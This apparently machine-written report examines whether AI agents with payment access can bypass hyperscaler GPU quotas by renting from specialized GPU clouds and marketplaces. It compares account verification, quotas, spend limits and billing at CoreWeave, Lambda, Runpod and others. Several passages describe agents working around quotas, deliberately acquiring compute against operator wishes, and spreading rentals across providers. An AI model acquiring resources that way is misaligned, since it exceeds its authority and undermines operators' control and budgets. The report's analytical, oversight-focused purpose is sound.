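# Specialized GPU clouds and compute marketplaces as ways around hyperscaler quotas

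## What a cloud quota limits, and what an agent needs to rent GPUs elsewhere

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet, usually by the second or by the hour. The largest general-purpose providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Some of their machines contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Hyperscalers set quotas, which cap how much of a resource one account may use at once, such as the number of GPUs in a region, even if the customer can afford more.

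Some customers now let AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) rent GPUs for them. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for it. A quota limits how many machines the agent can start on the operator's account, however badly it misjudges a job, so it looks like a useful backstop to the operator. But an agent that can pay might rent GPUs from another company. Whether that gets it past the quota depends on what the quota limits and what the other company requires from customers.

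### A cap on one account

According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, each account on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has a separate quota in each region for each group of machine types. The quotas are measured in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), which are shares of a processor. In the edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, the default is 5 vCPUs for ordinary machines and 0 for the P and G families, which have GPUs. Under these defaults, a new customer can start a small web server but no GPU machines. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a launch that would exceed the quota fails, and the customer must reduce usage or request a higher quota.

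Regional quotas can confuse users. In a thread on AWS's help forum, *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?*, a user with a quota of 8 P-family vCPUs in one region still got an error giving the limit as 0, and wondered which region the request had gone to.

The reasons cloud providers give for starting new accounts at a quota of zero concern billing and capacity. AWS says quotas on new accounts let customers build up their use gradually and make a sudden spike less likely to end in a large bill. Google Cloud cites fairness among its users and protection against overloading. Quotas set for these reasons reveal little about who the customer is, and they were not designed to restrain an agent with its own goals.

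AWS raises quotas automatically as an account's usage grows, and the account holder can also request an increase. Google Cloud requires two requests for GPUs, one for the particular chip in a particular region and one for the total across all regions. According to Google Cloud's *GPU quota*, the applicant then receives an email with the approval or, in some cases, the next steps after a refusal. A person may review the request, and any questions from support staff about what the machines are for are the closest the quota system comes to checking a customer's purpose. According to *Requesting Quota Increase*, in the 2024 documentation of SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on several clouds, users should expect the review to take a few days and should answer any such questions by email.

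On Google Cloud, the basic Owner and Editor roles include permission to change quotas by default. An operator who gives an agent one of these roles, perhaps only so that it can start machines, also lets it request a higher quota.

Cloud quotas apply to accounts or projects rather than to people or programs. AWS sets them for each account in each region. Google Cloud generally sets them for each project, a container for resources within a customer's account, and also limits the number of projects. All the applications in a project share one quota, whatever IP addresses they use, and usage in one project does not count against another's quota. Two agents working in the same project therefore compete for the same allowance, but an agent with legitimate access to a second project can use that project's allowance too. An operator with accounts at both AWS and Google Cloud has separate quotas at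 each, and neither quota counts machines rented from any other provider.

A quota caps how much can run at once but not for how long, so it doesn't cap total spending. A machine that fits within the quota can stay on for a year, adding to the bill every hour.

### The other places that rent out GPUs

A GPU cloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs in data centers that it runs or leases. Analysts also use the word "neocloud", and ABI Research's *AI Neocloud Firm Lambda Raises US$480 Million* uses the two terms interchangeably. The business predates the current AI boom. Lambda's founders started the company in 2012 out of frustration with their AWS bills on earlier projects. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency-mining firm called Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). It already did some AI work when Ethereum, the currency it mined, abandoned mining. According to The Block,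 it then shifted its focus to AI, helped by the demand that followed ChatGPT.

These companies grew large because GPUs were scarce. The investment firm Activant Capital describes a period when an hour on an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, cost $8 or more, which gave anyone with spare GPUs a strong reason to rent them out. Nvidia helped by allocating chips to the newcomers, which also served its own interests. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* says chip producers deliberately widened their range of buyers and made those buyers compete, to the point that some producers became customers of the GPU clouds they had supplied. CoreWeave's revenue went from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, and its data centers from 10 to 43, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

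GPU clouds sell a narrower product than hyperscalers do. CoreWeave's chief executive told Fortune that his company had built a Maserati, while the general-purpose clouds had built minivans. GPU clouds can also be cheaper. Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* cites savings of up to two thirds, though the 30 to 50 percent discounts it attributes to CoreWeave come with multi-year contracts. CoreWeave's customers generally sign such contracts and pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. The company also rents on demand and charges by usage, which would suit an agent with a short job better.

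On a compute marketplace, many independent owners, called hosts, rent out machines through a platform that handles accounts and payment. Vast.ai's *Press Kit* lists more than 350 hosts and more than 40 data centers, with prices set by supply and demand. *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) also mentions hardware kept in owners' garages. Because renters deal with the platform, they may never learn who owns the machine. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU providers, complained that Vast.ai showed them little about a host's identity beyond its country.

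Specialized GPU clouds and marketplaces still account for the smaller part of the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership is only a rough guide to what can be rented, because these companies use many of their chips themselves and the other 29 percent includes many chips that GPU clouds don't own. But market share hardly matters to an agent with one job, because many tasks need only a handful of GPUs and the alternatives have far more than that.

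### Four things every renter needs

A person, company or program that wants to rent a GPU needs an account and payment that the provider accepts, a limit high enough for the job, and available machines.

An agent first needs an account, and the provider decides who gets one. Account verification is whatever the provider checks before letting an account rent, such as an email address, a card, an identity document or a company. A working email address shows that someone can read the messages sent there, while a company check connects the account to an organization that somebody can call, invoice or sue. Providers vary widely in what they check, partly by choice and partly because of what the law does or does not require of them.

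Payment is a separate requirement, even where one card serves for both. The provider must accept the renter's payment method. A provider that bills in arrears is extending credit, so it has reason to care who will pay. With prepaid credit, the renter pays before use and the machines stop when the balance runs out, so the provider risks less on a stranger. Prepayment also limits the operator's loss to the balance, as long as the agent cannot top it up.

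A second provider's counterpart to the hyperscaler's quota may be a cap on the number of GPUs or a spend limit, which caps the money an account may spend per hour or in total. If rents rise, an account with a fixed spend limit can rent fewer GPUs, while an account with a GPU cap can still rent the same number at a higher price.

Neither good standing nor a generous limit guarantees that a provider has free machines. Google Cloud warns customers that a quota is only a maximum, so a request fails if a region has run out, even with quota to spare. The same is true of every provider, and it has mattered a good deal in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on GPUs in the spring at both hyperscalers and GPU clouds, with H100 rents up 40 percent. The GPU cloud Runpod, which benefits when customers feel urgency, reported much the same. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료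 22%↑*, reports that by September an hour on an H100 cost $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier, and attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips. Large buyers also reserve capacity years ahead. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the GPU cloud Nscale and about $35 billion to Lambda, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*. A renter who changes providers gets a different limit but still faces any shortage that affects every provider.

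H100s can be affordable even when they are scarce. At September's price, eight cost about $630 a day, which many company cards can cover. The account and the limit therefore deserve at least as much attention as the money.

### What the agent holds

"An agent that can pay" covers several situations, and the quota means something different in each.

An agent that holds only credentials for one cloud account can spend the operator's money only with that provider. The provider bills the payment method on file, and the agent never handles the card. It would have no account or means of paying at a second company. The quota therefore limits the agent's GPU use as the operator expects, provided that nobody has raised it and the agent lacks permission to request an increase.

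If the agent also has a payment method, such as a card number or a funded digital wallet, it can try to buy from any provider that accepts it, so the outcome depends more on companies the operator may have no relationship with. The agent still has to open an account, and whether it can do so in its operator's name, or at all, depends on the new provider's account verification. If it gets in, it starts under that provider's limit for new accounts. The operator's best remaining control is the payment method: how much money it holds, which sellers it works with, and whether someone must approve a purchase.

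When an agent has a funded account at a second provider, its operator has opened the account, passed any checks and put in the money. The operator has decided to let the agent rent there, so the agent has not escaped anything by doing so.

| What the agent holds | Account at a second provider | Payment there | Limit there | Free machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials for one cloud account | None | None | Does not arise | Does not arise |
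| Those credentials and a payment method | Must pass account verification | Only if the provider takes that method | The provider's limit for new accounts | Depends on supply |
| A funded account at a second provider | The operator has opened it | The operator has paid in | The provider's limit and the balance | Depends on supply |

### What the agent is doing

Agents can run up the same bill through quite different conduct. The most ordinary is accidental overspending, in which the agent does its assigned task in the intended place but wastes money. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes a case from May 2026 in which an operator gave an agent access to AWS and asked it to scan a hobbyists' computer network. The agent launched five machines with 48 vCPUs each, for a job that Cross thinks a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done.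 The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

One of those machines alone needs more than nine times the default quota of 5 vCPUs, so the account's quota must already have been well above the default. Quotas can grow with an account's history, and an owner who remembers the older, lower limit may overestimate how well the account is protected. No GPUs were involved, but at September's prices $6,531 would rent eight H100s for about ten days.

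Spending can also get out of control without anyone renting too many machines. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reports that an internal Amazon job using Anthropic's Claude models cost $1.8 million, ran 860 percent over budget and failed. Controlling this kind of overspending requires a budget with a hard stop rather than a cap on simultaneous machines.

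An agent might also work around a quota just to complete its task. Suppose an operator asks an agent to fine-tune a model, and the agent gets the error showing that its GPU limit is 0. It has a company card for buying software, so it opens an account with a GPU cloud and finishes the job there. The operator might be delighted, or might have had good reasons for keeping the data with the first provider. This is awkward for anyone relying on quotas, because the quota is what led the agent to look for another provider.

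Safety researchers worry most about an agent that deliberately acquires compute against its operator's wishes. The agent knows, or has every reason to know, that its operator would refuse, and gets the machines anyway, perhaps for a purpose unrelated to its task. Whether this has happened, rather than a workaround, depends on what the operator had forbidden and what the agent understood, and the evidence for both is in instructions and logs. A GPU cloud provider sees only an account, a payment and a request for eight GPUs, which look the same whether the agent is careless, resourceful or disobedient.

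How much a quota limits an agent depends on what the agent has and what it is trying to do. An agent confined to one account can't exceed the GPU cap until someone lifts it. If the agent can pay another provider, the questions are when the hyperscaler's quota still limits it and, when it doesn't, what the second provider imposes instead.

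## CoreWeave: a sales team approves the customer first

An organization has to apply to use CoreWeave's cloud, and CoreWeave has to accept it before anyone gets a login. An agent with a company card and a job that needs eight H100s therefore cannot simply sign up.

### From first contact to first login

CoreWeave's activation instructions, updated in March 2026, start after the company has approved an organization. The sales team emails an invitation to the person who created the organization. That person activates the account and reaches the Cloud Console, the website where customers manage their machines. This first user becomes an administrator by default and can invite colleagues, who must sign in with the email address that received the invitation and cannot change it later. Instead of inviting colleagues individually, customers can have CoreWeave automatically copy users and groups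 from their staff directory, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra.

An older document, CoreWeave's *Quickstart Guide*, describes the earlier stages in more detail. Applicants filled in a contact form, and staff reviewed every application by hand, which could take up to three business days. Successful applicants received a link to a sign-up form with their name and email address already filled in and locked. They then entered a payment card, and some faced another review. According to CoreWeave's *Request an Upgrade*, a new organization could still use only some features. It had to ask support for full access to Kubernetes, the software customers use to run programs across many machines.

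The current onboarding instructions still include the approval and the invitation but no longer mention a three-day review, a card or a restricted start. The checks may still be as strict as before. CoreWeave now bases each invoice on the customer's contract terms, so its salespeople may arrange payment before sending the invitation.

Under either version, being able to pay is not enough for an agent to open an account on its own. In the older process, CoreWeave took a card only after it had approved the applicant. An agent that needed GPUs the same day also couldn't use CoreWeave if the review took days.

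### What the approval establishes

After approval, CoreWeave can connect the account to an organization and to at least one person there whose address it knows. But both the old and new instructions describe only the steps, not the criteria. The review might amount to a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business verifies a customer's identity, as banks must. Or it might be mostly a salesperson's judgment about whether the customer will spend enough to be worth serving.

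CoreWeave has a strong financial reason to vet large customers closely. It pays for much of its hardware with loans secured on customers' contracts, and it tells investors that its customers' strong credit helps lower its borrowing costs. Lenders have much less reason to care about a customer who rents a few machines for a weekend.

CoreWeave approves the organization, and the organization's administrators choose who uses the account. Those users can create API access tokens, which let programs act on their behalf. CoreWeave can trace a token to an organization and to a user or other identity, but it cannot tell from the token whether a person, a script or an agent is using it. If something goes wrong, CoreWeave knows which organization to contact, but that organization needs its own records to work out what happened.

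### How CoreWeave sells capacity

CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from long-term contracts, which averaged about five years at the end of 2025, up from four a year earlier. CoreWeave had then yet to earn $60.7 billion from them, or $66.8 billion by its broader measure, which it calls backlog. The backlog has since roughly doubled to $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is about nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $3.66 billion per quarter.

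A newly approved customer therefore competes for machines with companies that reserved theirs long ago. In August the chief executive said that capacity was sold out and that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity*, 2026).

Customers can buy capacity in four ways, according to CoreWeave's *Capacity plans*:

| Plan | How a customer gets machines | What the customer pays | Guaranteed? |
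|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved Instances | Arranges them with an account executive | A flat rate for every hour, used or idle | Yes |
| Flex Reservations | Arranges them with an account executive | A holding rate for every hour, plus a usage rate while machines run | Yes |
| On-Demand | Starts them within its quota | Usage only | No |
| Spot | Starts them within a separate quota | Usage only, at a reduced rate | No, and CoreWeave can reclaim them at any time |

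These plans affect how an operator would learn that an agent had used too much compute. Every 30 seconds, CoreWeave's billing system counts a customer's usage against its Reserved Instances first, then its Flex Reservations. It bills the rest as On-Demand and lists Spot machines separately. If an agent uses idle Reserved Instances, the bill stays the same, so the operator could not detect this use from the total. If the agent's usage exceeds the reservations, On-Demand charges begin without a new contract or a call to the account executive.

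### Whether an agent inside an approved organization can use more

An agent that already works for an approved customer doesn't need the sales team's approval. How much compute it can use depends on CoreWeave's quotas and the permissions the customer has given it.

CoreWeave says its quotas exist to ensure fair usage and prevent abuse. It sets a customer's starting quotas according to their subscription plan. Each quota covers one type of machine in one zone, and Spot machines have a separate quota. To find the most that an agent could start, an operator has to add the quotas together. Suppose an organization has a quota of 10 eight-H100 machines in each of two zones, and the same again for Spot. Each of the four quotas allows 80 GPUs, so together they allow 320. At September's market price, 320 H100s would cost about $25,000 a day, if that many were available.

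If a customer requests more machines than its quota allows, AWS returns an error and provides none, while CoreWeave queues as many as will fit and discards the rest. An agent with a quota of 10 that asks for 100 machines by mistake could therefore get all 10 from CoreWeave. The exception is equipment such as the GB200 and GB300, which CoreWeave provides only in whole units of 18 machines, so a customer with room for only 17 gets none.

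Usage can also grow without anyone making a new request. Customers can turn on an autoscaler, which adds machines to a group as the work increases, up to a maximum the customer sets. With two groups that each have a maximum of 10, the autoscaler can request up to 20 machines in total. These machines count toward the organization's quota, which limits the two groups' combined usage.

To raise a quota, the customer sends CoreWeave a support ticket. CoreWeave asks that requests for more capacity give the type and number of machines, the location, the plan, the dates and whether the work is training, inference (running a finished model) or batch processing. An agent with access to the support account could write such a ticket, but CoreWeave would still have to agree. CoreWeave's older documentation promised that no one would become an organization administrator without an existing administrator's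 approval. The current list of what to include in a capacity request doesn't mention an administrator's approval. Support staff may ask for it anyway, but an operator who wants to be sure that an administrator has approved a request should control who can file tickets.

Spot machines are the easiest for an agent to add. CoreWeave introduced them in March 2026, and *Spot Node Pools* describes them as pay-as-you-go, with no long-term commitment. In September, CoreWeave added a programming interface, still in beta, that lets customers compare which zones are most likely to have Spot capacity. The comparison excludes zones that belong to a single customer, and CoreWeave does not offer its GB200 and GB300 machines as Spot. An agent with the right permissions can look for spare GPUs and start them without involving a person at CoreWeave or the customer's company. CoreWeave may take the machines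 back, so they are a poor choice for work that cannot be interrupted.

The operator sets those permissions. In CoreWeave's access policies, administrators specify who may create clusters (groups of machines that work together), manage users or view billing. Since June 2026 CoreWeave has supplied default policies for administrators and viewers. An agent that only reports on usage shouldn't need more than a viewer's access, while one with an administrator's access could create clusters and invite new users. But clusters have a separate permission system, which is part of Kubernetes, and CoreWeave's groups of machines are themselves Kubernetes objects. An operator who restricts an agent in the Cloud Console should therefore also check what it can do inside each cluster.

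CoreWeave encourages customers to automate this work. Programs can create, change and delete clusters through its programming interfaces or through Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from configuration files. In September 2026 the company released Mission Control Agent, which customers can use to investigate problems in their CoreWeave environment and request certain changes. CoreWeave also provides tools for customers' own AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Some of these tools can make changes, so an operator should find out which changes are possible before connecting an agent.

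A sudden rise in usage inside an approved organization may not stand out to CoreWeave. The company says about 85 percent of its revenue growth in 2025 came from existing customers, so it expects good customers to expand rapidly. The operator is better placed to know whether the growth makes sense. Besides alerts, CoreWeave offers a page that compares measured with billable usage, which would show if an agent was using Reserved Instances that the operator believed were idle. Since September, customers have also been able to export hourly usage records. But someone has to check these figures, whereas quotas and permissions apply automatically.

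### Other ways to use the same GPUs

The sales team's approval covers organizations that rent machines through the Cloud Console, but CoreWeave also sells computing in other forms. In 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, and OpenPipe, which trains agents by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. That October the two launched what CoreWeave calls the first publicly available serverless reinforcement learning service. In a serverless service, the customer submits a job and the provider chooses and runs the machines. CoreWeave now also offers serverless inference and sandboxes. It documents these products alongside those of Weights & Biases, separately from its infrastructure.

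It is unclear whether a new customer can buy them without the sales team's approval. CoreWeave's getting-started guide applies account activation and invitations to "all CoreWeave users", which suggests that everyone needs approval. But the guide is about the Cloud Console and renting machines, so it may not cover these products. "Publicly available" suggests that no approval is needed, though CoreWeave also offers its ordinary cloud to the public and still approves each organization. An insurer or regulator would need to ask CoreWeave about each product separately.

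The answer matters because an agent may not need to rent a GPU. The agent in the earlier example, which hit a GPU quota of 0 while trying to fine-tune a model, needed a trained model. A training service could supply one without giving the agent control of any machine. That work would be subject to the service's own limits on usage and spending, rather than the hyperscaler's quota or CoreWeave's quotas on machines.

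If CoreWeave does sell serverless products with lighter checks, an agent that can pay might run jobs on the company's GPUs even though it could not get an account to rent them. That could be reasonable, since a customer who submits jobs to a service has less control over the hardware than one who rents whole machines. But a regulator could not then learn who was using the serverless products from CoreWeave's approval of organizations.

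Even a strict rule for every CoreWeave product would cover only direct customers. Many of these customers are AI companies that use the GPUs to serve their own customers, and CoreWeave describes these companies as the main way businesses outside the AI industry get access to AI. Several hyperscalers are also CoreWeave customers. If a hyperscaler offers GPUs rented from CoreWeave to its own users, an agent could run on CoreWeave's hardware but would still be subject to the hyperscaler's quota.

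## Lambda, DigitalOcean, Vultr, Latitude.sh and Verda: self-service with graded limits

An agent with a company card that needs eight H100s has to wait for CoreWeave's sales team, but it may be able to rent them from Lambda without going through sales. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists a machine with eight H100s at $3.99 per GPU-hour, or about $766 a day before tax, and customers can start one themselves within minutes. The agent can do this if its card passes Lambda's check, any limit on the account allows it, and a machine is free.

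### What Lambda requires before the first rental

Lambda describes three steps: create an account, add a billing address and credit card, and launch a machine. It says it needs the address and card for tax and fraud reasons. According to Lambda's *Managing billing*, the company tests each card with a $10 pre-authorization charge, which it refunds in a few days. It takes only major credit cards, not debit or prepaid cards, and a wrong security code or ZIP code makes the payment fail. It flags purchases made through a VPN as suspicious. It supports purchases from 18 countries and territories, plus every EU country except Lithuania. An older version of the list excluded Romania instead of Lithuania and included Saudi Arabia, so operators may want to check the current one.

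A successful check shows that a card company has extended credit to someone and that the billing details match. The card company has normally identified its customer, so Lambda relies partly on its work. Lambda's published steps don't include an identity document or a review of the customer's business.

Because Lambda doesn't accept prepaid cards, operators also lose a simple way to cap an agent's spending. They need a credit card, whose limit may be much higher than the job requires.

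Once a Lambda account has a card, programs can start machines through the company's API. Nous Research's *Lambda Labs Gpu Cloud*, a set of instructions for its Hermes agent, treats the account and payment method as setup to finish before the first launch. But in *Support*, a thread on Lambda's forum, a customer could not launch anything because Lambda's system did not recognize their verified card. A support engineer blamed a caching fault and advised waiting 24 hours after adding a card.

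### Whether Lambda caps an account

Lambda's billing documentation lists no default cap on machines or GPUs, and no procedure for requesting a higher one. Lambda may still have an unpublished cap, since most cloud providers, according to SkyPilot, limit how many machines a customer can run in a region. An insurer or operator who needs the number will have to ask Lambda.

Lambda did publish a rate limit in an older version of its *Cloud API*, which accepted one launch request every 10 seconds. At one eight-GPU machine per request, an agent could still request 48 GPUs in a minute, so this limit does little to contain a mistake.

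A shortage of machines may contain it better. In *Lambda*, their review of the company, Nanos, Nishball and Patel wrote that users generally regard it as the top provider of on-demand machines, with the largest fleet. But when the three tried to rent one, the options were mostly grayed out because Lambda had sold out. An operator can't rely on shortages as a safeguard, because machines become available whenever another customer finishes.

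Lambda also bills after use, sending an invoice each week for the previous week. Eight H100s running all week would cost about $5,363. Even operators with promotional credits get little warning, because the credit balance doesn't reflect recent use until the weekly billing cycle ends. A failed charge doesn't necessarily stop the machines. According to an older document, Lambda's *Billing*, the company may suspend an account after four failed attempts to charge the card, and may eventually delete its files and refer the debt for collection. A card's credit limit is therefore a poor substitute for a spend limit, because the customer already owes the money by the time the card is declined.

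Lambda customers have asked for a spend limit they can set themselves. In *How do I set a spend limit on Lambda Cloud?*, a forum user worried about accidentally leaving a machine running, and Lambda replied that it had no such feature. In another thread, *Feature Request*, staff said engineers were studying whether they could build one. Another user pointed out that this might be hard because, when a job reaches the limit, the provider must either kill work that the customer may be unable to resume or let the debt grow. That user suggested billing alerts in the meantime. Lambda's current billing instructions describe a page for monitoring costs but no spend limit, so an operator who wants a hard stop has to build it.

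### Clusters of 16 or more GPUs

Lambda's largest self-service machine has eight GPUs. For jobs that need more GPUs working closely together, it sells 1-Click Clusters, which start at 16 GPUs. In Lambda's July 2024 launch announcement for the clusters, an executive promised a self-service model with "no humans in the loop". Lambda's earlier sales page, *On-demand, datacenter-scale AI compute*, invited customers to "Skip all the GPU quotas and sales meetings".

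Reserving a cluster involves people at Lambda. According to Lambda's *Introduction* to the clusters, a customer chooses the type, region and duration in the console and submits a reservation request. Lambda confirms receipt within minutes, but the customer must wait for approval. Lambda then emails an invoice, and a customer who doesn't pay within 10 days risks losing the reservation. The cluster starts automatically on the agreed date. Customers cannot extend a reservation and must request a new one.

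Lambda still advertised its clusters as "self-serve supercomputers" in October 2026, but the button beside every price reads "Talk to our team". A summary on the page for AI agents describes a contact form that asks about the organization and its goals. A shortage of GPUs might explain part of the move away from self-service, since a company that can sell everything it has can be choosy about its customers.

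The minimum reservation is two weeks, which costs about $33,100 for sixteen H100s at $6.16 per GPU-hour. Two ordinary eight-GPU machines would cost about $21,500 for the same period. The cluster costs more because a much faster network connects its machines, which only some jobs need. An agent whose job can run on separate machines can avoid the approval process, so Lambda's review covers tightly connected clusters rather than all large rentals.

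### When the bank asks a person

An online card payment can also involve 3-D Secure, a check in which the bank that issued the card may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment. Neither the agent nor the provider controls this check. AWS's *Managing your payment verifications* lists the usual methods: a one-time code sent by text message, the bank's mobile app, or biometrics such as a fingerprint. Banks send the codes only to the card's registered owner. If the bank asks for confirmation, the agent's purchase has to wait for a person.

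Some providers require cards that support this step. Genesis Cloud, another GPU provider, accepts only credit cards secured with 3-D Secure, to prevent fraud (Panchal, *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*). But a bank doesn't have to ask the cardholder to verify every payment on such a card.

The bank is most likely to involve the cardholder when someone first adds the card. After that, the provider can usually charge the saved card without the cardholder present. Lambda charges weekly, while DigitalOcean charges a customer's default payment method automatically in each billing cycle. A cardholder might confirm Lambda's $10 test charge without approving any particular machine, then hear nothing more until the first weekly bill, which could be $5,363 for eight H100s.

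A bank can still interrupt later payments. After Lambda changed its billing system, some customers received emails saying their payments had failed because they lacked 3-D Secure authentication. Lambda told them in an older FAQ that a valid card should work in the next billing cycle, or that they could re-enter the card and authenticate it. When a provider bills after use, a failed payment comes too late to prevent the spending. An operator who wants a person to approve each rental should require that approval before the agent can launch a machine, rather than rely on the bank.

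### Four providers that raise limits with trust

Latitude.sh, DigitalOcean and Vultr rent out ordinary servers as well as GPUs, while Verda's *Quotas* describes the limits at a specialized GPU cloud. All four give customers more room as they pay bills or explain their plans, but they limit different things:

| Provider | What the limit covers | Published starting limit | How a customer gets more |
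|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude.sh | Spending on hourly plans | $100 | Consistent payments raise it to $500; the sales team handles higher limits |
| DigitalOcean | The unpaid balance, which triggers an early charge | Depends on the account's tier | Moves to a higher tier |
| Vultr | Number of machines and their total cost | None | Submits a form with the organization's size and intended use |
| Verda | Number of GPUs, with a separate quota for spot GPUs | None | Submits a request with a reason |

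Latitude.sh restricts an account until the customer has passed two checks. The customer first adds a credit card, and the company places a temporary $5 hold on it. The customer then either provides a government-issued identity document or buys $100 of credit, which can be paid for in cryptocurrency. Unlike the document, the purchase does not connect the account to a named person and shows only that the customer has $100 to spend. Because customers can choose the purchase, a regulator could not assume that Latitude.sh has seen an identity document for every verified account.

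The starting limit is small but enough for some useful work. At September's market price, $100 would rent eight H100s for just under four hours, and $500 would rent them for about 19 hours. Latitude.sh does not specify the period the limit covers, which matters a lot for an agent that runs for months.

DigitalOcean accepts debit cards, which Lambda refuses, but rejects virtual and prepaid cards. A virtual card is an electronic-only card number, which companies often use to give an employee or a program a fixed budget. Google Cloud warns that it may also reject both kinds. These rules hinder fraudsters, but they also hinder careful operators who want to give an agent a card with little money on it. DigitalOcean offers alternatives, including PayPal and, for some customers, stablecoins.

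DigitalOcean normally charges for each month's use on the first day of the next month. It charges earlier if the balance reaches an amount set by the account's tier, according to DigitalOcean's *Billing*. This reduces how much credit the company gives a customer it doesn't know well, but it doesn't stop the agent from spending more if the card keeps working.

Vultr overstates what its payment check can do. It says a valid payment method verifies the customer's identity and protects the company from automated abuse, but it accepts digital currencies as well as credit and debit cards, PayPal and Alipay. A bank card can be traced to someone a bank has identified, while a cryptocurrency payment may show only that the payer controls some funds. To raise an account's limits, the customer confirms the profile information, selects the organization's size, describes the intended use and types a name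 as a signature. The signature commits the customer to the answers but does not show whether a person or an agent typed them.

Verda asks for the most explanation. A customer who wants a higher quota must describe the project, the expected workload and the timeline, and can have only one open request for each resource. Verda typically reviews requests within about one business day. It can approve all or part of the increase or refuse it, and it explains any refusal or reduction. An agent with access to the account could write the request, as it could at CoreWeave, but Verda could compare the description with later use.

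Unlike Google Cloud, Verda counts usage across all projects a customer owns, so a second project does not increase the number of GPUs available.

Moving from a hyperscaler to a smaller provider therefore often means meeting another quota. Parasail's *Quota Management* gives a default limit of four GPUs of any type per user across the company's batch and dedicated services, while RunPod limits hourly spending. At the GPU cloud Crusoe, even a higher quota doesn't give customers access to the most sought-after chips. According to Crusoe's *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, customers who want H100s or B200s must arrange a reservation contract with the sales team.

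Hyperscalers similarly favor established customers. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* guide, a project with an established billing history receives GPU quota automatically after requesting it, while free trial accounts get none by default. A customer who has paid Google Cloud bills for years could face a tighter limit when joining another provider. But four GPUs or $100 of computing may be enough for the job if a new customer's hyperscaler quota is zero.

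### Whether separate limits add up

An agent can use several providers at once. If it could use accounts at five providers, each with Parasail's default limit of four GPUs, it could rent up to 20 in total. At September's market price, 20 H100s would cost about $1,574 a day.

How useful those 20 GPUs are depends on the job. If the agent has a million documents to classify with a small model that fits on one GPU, it can give each GPU 50,000 of them. The GPUs don't need to communicate, so the agent can use all 20 across the five accounts. If the job needs a model that only fits on eight GPUs in one machine, none of the five accounts can run it. Parasail gives the example of a batch job for the large model DeepSeek V3. The job needs eight H100s, and Parasail's default quota would block it.

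Training a large model across several machines is harder still, because the machines must keep exchanging their results. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At two bytes each, one full set of updates is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Lambda's network speeds give a rough idea of how long it would take to send that set once:

| Connection | Maximum speed | Time to send 1,120 gigabits |
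|---|---|---|
| Between machines in a 1-Click Cluster | 3,200 gigabits per second | 0.35 seconds |
| Between ordinary machines in Lambda's Utah or Texas region | 200 gigabits per second | 5.6 seconds |
| From either region to the internet | 20 gigabits per second | 56 seconds |

The slower speeds come from Lambda's *Getting started*. The internet figure is for the whole region, so one customer might get much less. In the simplest form of training, the machines exchange updates after every step, and a run can take many thousands of steps, so GPUs at different providers would spend most of their time waiting. Some training methods exchange updates less often, which reduces the waiting, but 20 GPUs spread across providers are still a poor replacement for 20 in one cluster.

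A customer who uses several providers also has to start again with each one, because paying Latitude.sh reliably does not raise the customer's limit at Verda. Some companies also check whether their customers have multiple accounts. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Payment FAQ*, for example, a customer can link a bank card to only one Alibaba Cloud account at a time, though this rule does not affect the card's use at other companies.

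The operator may be the only party able to see the total across all five providers. If every account uses the same card, the charges appear on one statement, but they may appear too late. Suppose the card has a $5,000 credit limit and all five providers bill weekly after use, as Lambda does. Twenty H100s would run up $5,000 in charges in a little over three days, and the operator would owe about $11,000 by the end of the week, before the first bills arrived.

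## RunPod: prepaid credit and a default hourly spend limit

Runpod (formerly written RunPod) takes payment before a customer uses any GPUs, while Lambda bills afterward. A Runpod customer who deposits $200 can lose at most $200, unless a person or program adds more. Runpod also limits each account's spending, by default to $80 per hour. Eight H100s cost less than half of that, so the limit would not stop an agent with a company card from renting them.

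### Credit first, machines second

According to Runpod's *Billing overview*, customers buy credit in advance on the billing page, in an amount they choose. New customers can start with as little as $10. Runpod does not refund credit or let customers withdraw it. It charges for machines by the second while they run and deducts the cost from the balance.

Runpod rents machines with one or more GPUs, which it calls Pods. To start a Pod, a customer must have enough credit to run it for an hour. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the SXM version of the H100, the faster of the two main versions, at $4.39 per hour. A Pod with eight of them therefore requires a balance of at least $35.12, while $10 is enough for a Pod with two. Runpod applies this rule to each new Pod separately, so a customer with several Pods may not have enough credit to run them all for an hour.

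When the balance reaches zero, Runpod stops every Pod. Data on a network volume (storage separate from the Pod) survives at first, but storage charges continue, and Runpod may eventually delete the volume if nobody pays. Pods without a network volume lose their data permanently. Billing runs every five minutes, so an account might go slightly below zero, but five minutes at $80 per hour costs only $6.67.

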